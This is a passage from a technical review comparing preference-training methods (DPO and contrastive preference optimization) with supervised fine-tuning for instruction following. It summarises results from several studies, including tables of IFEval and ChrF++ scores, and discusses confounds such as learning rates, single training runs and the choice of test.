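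| Training | English IFEval | Finnish IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.97 | 34.48 |
| DPO on 7,221 English pairs | 43.55 | 36.65 |
| DPO on 6,037 Finnish pairs | 41.76 | 36.01 |
| DPO on both | 44.69 | 37.80 |

All three DPO runs improved both scores, and the English pairs raised the Finnish score slightly more than the Finnish pairs did. Some are small, but such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Zosa and colleagues trained seven SFT models on the same English conversations and different amounts of Finnish data. The models' English scores ranged from 36.39 to 39.97, a spread as large as the gain from DPO on English pairs.

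Two changes to the SFT stage did not raise the English score. Calculating the loss only on the answers, not on the prompts, left it at 39.84, and adding noise to the model's representation of the words lowered it to 38.05. These runs reused the old conversations, and no run applied SFT to the chosen HelpSteer2 answers, which were new to the model.

### More SFT for the same number of steps

In *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) trained two older models, GPT2-XL and OpenLlama-3B, on half of Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers. After an initial round of SFT, they continued training each model with either more SFT or a preference loss for the same number of steps, a control that these studies lack.

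Their method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), compares the dataset's answer with several rejected ones at once. For $n$ rejected answers, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_c)}}{e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_c)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss. With one rejected answer, this is the DPO loss. With 11, as in most of the experiments, the balance changes. At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with a weight of ½ each. CPO pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of 11/12 and each rejected answer down with only 1/12. No single bad answer therefore has much influence.

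A second version also uses embeddings to rank the rejected answers by how close their meaning is to the dataset's answer. It then trains the model to prefer closer answers over more distant ones.

Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of rejected answer. For the DPO run, GPT-3.5 wrote one unhelpful answer to each instruction. For CPO, the negatives were either samples from the model itself or a mixture of cheap substitutes: answers to other prompts, good answers with 15% of the tokens replaced, and good answers cut off early. GPT-3.5 then judged how often each trained model's answer beat the dataset's, on 1,000 test instructions:

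| Rejected answers | GPT2-XL | OpenLlama-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| One unhelpful answer from GPT-3.5 (DPO) | 38.3% | 55.5% |
| 11 cheap substitutes, ranked (CPO) | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| 11 of the model's own answers, ranked (CPO) | 50.6% | 64.3% |

The last OpenLlama run had only 200 steps instead of 1,000. Additional SFT for the same number of steps gave 50.5%, 13.8 points below CPO. Most of that gap came from the ranking, since using the model's own answers without it gave 56.0%, 5.5 points above SFT. However, each CPO step processes 12 times as many answers as an SFT step.

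DPO with GPT-3.5's unhelpful answers as the rejected responses scored 8.8 points below SFT on GPT2-XL and 3.3 points above it on OpenLlama-3B. With 1,000 test instructions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so only the GPT2-XL difference is clear.

Feng and colleagues suggest that DPO did poorly because a single irrelevant answer gives the model little to learn from. They did not test this, since the DPO and CPO runs differed in both the source and the number of rejected answers. The explanation also doesn't fit the loss of almost nine points, because a weak signal should leave the score roughly unchanged. Squeezing is another possible cause, because GPT2-XL would probably almost never write an answer in GPT-3.5's style.

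### A stronger model's failures as negatives

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFEval++, a test that adds nine variants of every IFEval prompt. For example, a variant might ask for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model solves a case only if it passes the original prompt and all nine variants. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but solved 78.4% of the cases.

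Dong and colleagues generated about 6,600 further prompt variants to see whether training could make models more reliable, and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answer each one 16 times. SFT on the answers that passed the checks steadily improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached more than 45% on IFEval++. For DPO, they added a rejected answer to every prompt, chosen at random from the failed samples, or the longest sample if none had failed. DPO on these pairs did worse than SFT.

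The researchers suspect that the rejected answers were partly right. An answer that breaks one constraint may obey the others, and training the model to avoid that answer could discourage it from obeying those too. They didn't test this idea, and they write that the experiment supports no conclusion about the best way to train. It is also unclear why partly correct rejected answers would do harm here. The chosen answer satisfies every constraint, so when the rejected answer breaks one, the pair doesn't reward the model for breaking any.

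The set-up suggests other causes. DPO used the same learning rate as SFT, 5 × 10⁻⁵, which may have been much too high for it. Many pairs probably contained no failed answer, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passes 92.1% of IFEval prompts. In those pairs the rejected answer was just the longest one, so the model learned to write less, which would hurt on prompts that set a minimum word count. The training prompts also closely resembled the test prompts, with only exact matches removed, which gives SFT an unusual advantage because it imitates correct answers.

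This DPO recipe failed, but the result doesn't show that constraint failures make bad negatives. Two simple tests remain to be run, one with a lower learning rate and one without the pairs that lack a failed answer.

### The same data with different negatives

Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, trained models to teach ten African languages to English speakers. Their DPO runs ended up on both sides of SFT, depending mainly on who wrote the rejected answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the chosen ones. The test, ChrF++, measures how many short sequences of characters and words an answer shares with a reference answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

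| Training | Source of rejected answers | ChrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.5 |
| SFT | – | 28.5 |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.3 |
| DPO | Gemma 2 2B | 29.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself | 25.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | Gemma 2 2B | 30.0 |

DPO beat SFT, even without an SFT stage before it, when the rejected responses came from Gemma. When they came from Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the trained model, DPO left the model performing much worse than it did with no training.

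The training settings also affected the scores. These two runs without SFT used β = 0.1 and three epochs. With β = 0.5, a larger batch and ten epochs, the scores were 25.9 for Gemma's answers and 25.2 for Llama's. Both are within 0.4 points of the untrained model's score, probably because the higher β kept the model close to its starting point.

Belay and colleagues conclude that SFT has to come first because DPO cannot give a model knowledge of a language that it lacks. Their main comparison uses only the run that scored 25.9. The run that scored 29.6, which is reported in an appendix, contradicts the conclusion for this model. The conclusion is better supported for Gemma 3 12B, the other model they trained. SFT raised its score from 26.8 to 34.0, whereas DPO alone reached at most 28.1. DPO after SFT added at most 1.9 points.

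They give a similar explanation for the poor result with the model's own answers. They argue that a model that knows little about a language cannot provide a clear contrast, while other models make a wider variety of mistakes. They compared the sources but not the variety of mistakes, so this explanation remains untested. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a different model, didn't help Llama-3-8B either. Similarity between the chosen and rejected answers, or a difference in their length, could also explain the pattern.

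SFT used about 37,700 tutoring dialogues and DPO used a separate set of about 31,000 pairs, so no run compares the two methods on the same data. An LLM judge also scored the models, partly on whether they did what the learner had asked. Llama's average score rose from 58.5 to 69.9, but it was scored only before SFT and after both stages, so the entire gain could come from SFT.

### Very small models and datasets

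Preference training may also be limited by the capacity of the model. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on two tasks that only loosely resemble instruction following.

In one of Feng and Yang's tasks, the model decided whether two questions meant the same thing. The chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one, so no model had to write the rejected answers. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT, 89.46% with DPO alone, and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. With only two possible answers, making one more likely makes the other less likely, so both methods teach nearly the same thing. Feng and Yang ran each version once and do not treat the differences as meaningful.

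The other task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. The model generated the rejected continuations, and Shakespeare's text was the chosen one. The score again measures overlap with the original. DPO raised the score by 0.19 points with 97 pairs from the sonnets used in SFT, and by 0.28 points with 65 pairs from sonnets the model hadn't seen. With 325 pairs, five for each of those 65 sonnets, the best score came before any DPO training. The same SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 points across 20 sampling seeds, so neither gain can be distinguished from random variation.

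Feng and Yang blame the failure with 325 pairs on repeating the same few prompts. They did not test this with 325 different prompts, and there are only about 155 sonnets. They also suggest that DPO needs larger models and more data, but they tested only one model size. The DPO loss in their paper leaves out the reference model, so their results may not apply to standard DPO.

### The results side by side

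The table adds earlier results relevant to the same comparison. A dash means the study had no such control or reported no such figure. Two numbers in a cell follow the order of the models or languages in that row.

| Study and trained model | Source of rejected answers | Test | Change from starting model | Control | Lead over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | A 3B model | IFEval | +1.8 | SFT on chosen answers | +3.7 |
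| The same | The same | IFEval | +1.8 | Reversed labels | +1.4 |
| Pan and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | Worst of five sampled answers | IFEval | +3.1 | SFT on chosen answers | +3.3 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Think | Qwen3 0.6B | IFEval | −4.5 | SFT on chosen answers | −0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Worse answers on request | IFEval | +1.1, −2.8 | SFT on good answers | +0.4, +0.5 |
| The same | Good answers to a neighbouring instruction | IFEval | +5.1, +3.6 | SFT on good answers | +4.4, +6.9 |
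| Wang and colleagues (BPS), Qwen3-4B | Its own failed answers | IFEval | +1.7 | Forward pairs only | +1.0 |
| Dong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B, failed or longest | IFEval++ | – | SFT on passing answers | Negative |
| Feng and colleagues, GPT2-XL and OpenLlama-3B | Unhelpful answers from GPT-3.5 | LLM judge | – | SFT, equal steps | −8.8, +3.3 |
| The same, with CPO | Own answers, ranked | LLM judge | – | SFT, equal steps | +3.5, +13.8 |
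| Belay and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | ChrF++ | −4.2 | SFT on other data | −7.2 |
| The same | Gemma 2 2B | ChrF++ | +4.1 | SFT on other data | +1.1 |
| The same, after SFT | The starting model | ChrF++ | −3.0 | – | – |
| Podolskiy and colleagues, Gamayun 1.5B | Mostly other models, 5% its own | IFEval | +15.5 | – | – |
| Zosa and colleagues, Poro 34B | Lower-scored HelpSteer2 answers | IFEval, English and Finnish | +4.7, +3.3 | – | – |
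| Corbeil and colleagues, MediPhi | Errors by GPT-4o on request | Clinical tests | +0.4 | – | – |
| Feng and Yang, GPT-2 | Its own sonnets | Overlap with original | 0 to +0.3 | – | – |

Only Geng and colleagues have all four runs. In their result, about half of DPO's lead over SFT arose because SFT made the model worse, so a comparison needs to include the untrained starting model. The same happened with the largest IFEval lead in the table, where DPO beat SFT by 6.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but SFT had lowered the score by 3.3 points. In such cases, a developer who decides against DPO would do better to leave the model alone than to continue SFT.

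### Starting point and source

Models that start with a low IFEval score have more room to improve, which may be why Gamayun's score rose so much while the Olmo 3 model's fell. But Poro started at about the same level as Gamayun and gained only 4.7 points in English. Poro's preference data had about 13,000 pairs, chosen for general helpfulness, while Gamayun's mixture was about twenty times larger and included pairs about constraints.

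After a strong SFT stage, more SFT can harm the model, as it did with Olmo 3, and this makes DPO look good by comparison. If the SFT stage was weak, the chosen answers may contain much that the model hasn't yet learned. Gains attributed to DPO could then have come from more SFT, as in the older experiments that Sharma and colleagues criticized. Among the studies in the table, Gamayun and Poro are the most likely to have this second problem.

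The source of the rejected answers can affect whether preference training outperforms SFT. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of preference training's lead over SFT appeared only when the rejected answers came from a neighbouring instruction. The same source can also help one model and hurt another. GPT-3.5's unhelpful answers hurt GPT2-XL but may have helped OpenLlama-3B, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers hurt Llama-3-8B but slightly improved Gemma 3 12B.

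### Repeated runs and the choice of test

Most scores in the table come from a single training run each. The exceptions are Pan and colleagues' scores and those for BPS. BPS's lead shrank by about two thirds when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment. If other single-run results shrink as much, several of the leads between 3 and 4 points would be too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for Gamayun and the loss for GPT2-XL are large enough that similar shrinkage is unlikely to reverse them.

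Which method scores better can depend on the test. If Pan and colleagues had used only AlpacaEval 2 and not IFEval, they would have seen almost no reason to use rejected answers.

ChrF++ and similar overlap measures favour SFT more directly, because they score an answer by how closely its wording matches a reference, and SFT trains a model to reproduce the wording of good answers. An answer that follows the prompt in different words scores lower. The overlap scores for AfriLangTutor and the sonnets are therefore poor evidence about instruction following, whichever method they favour.
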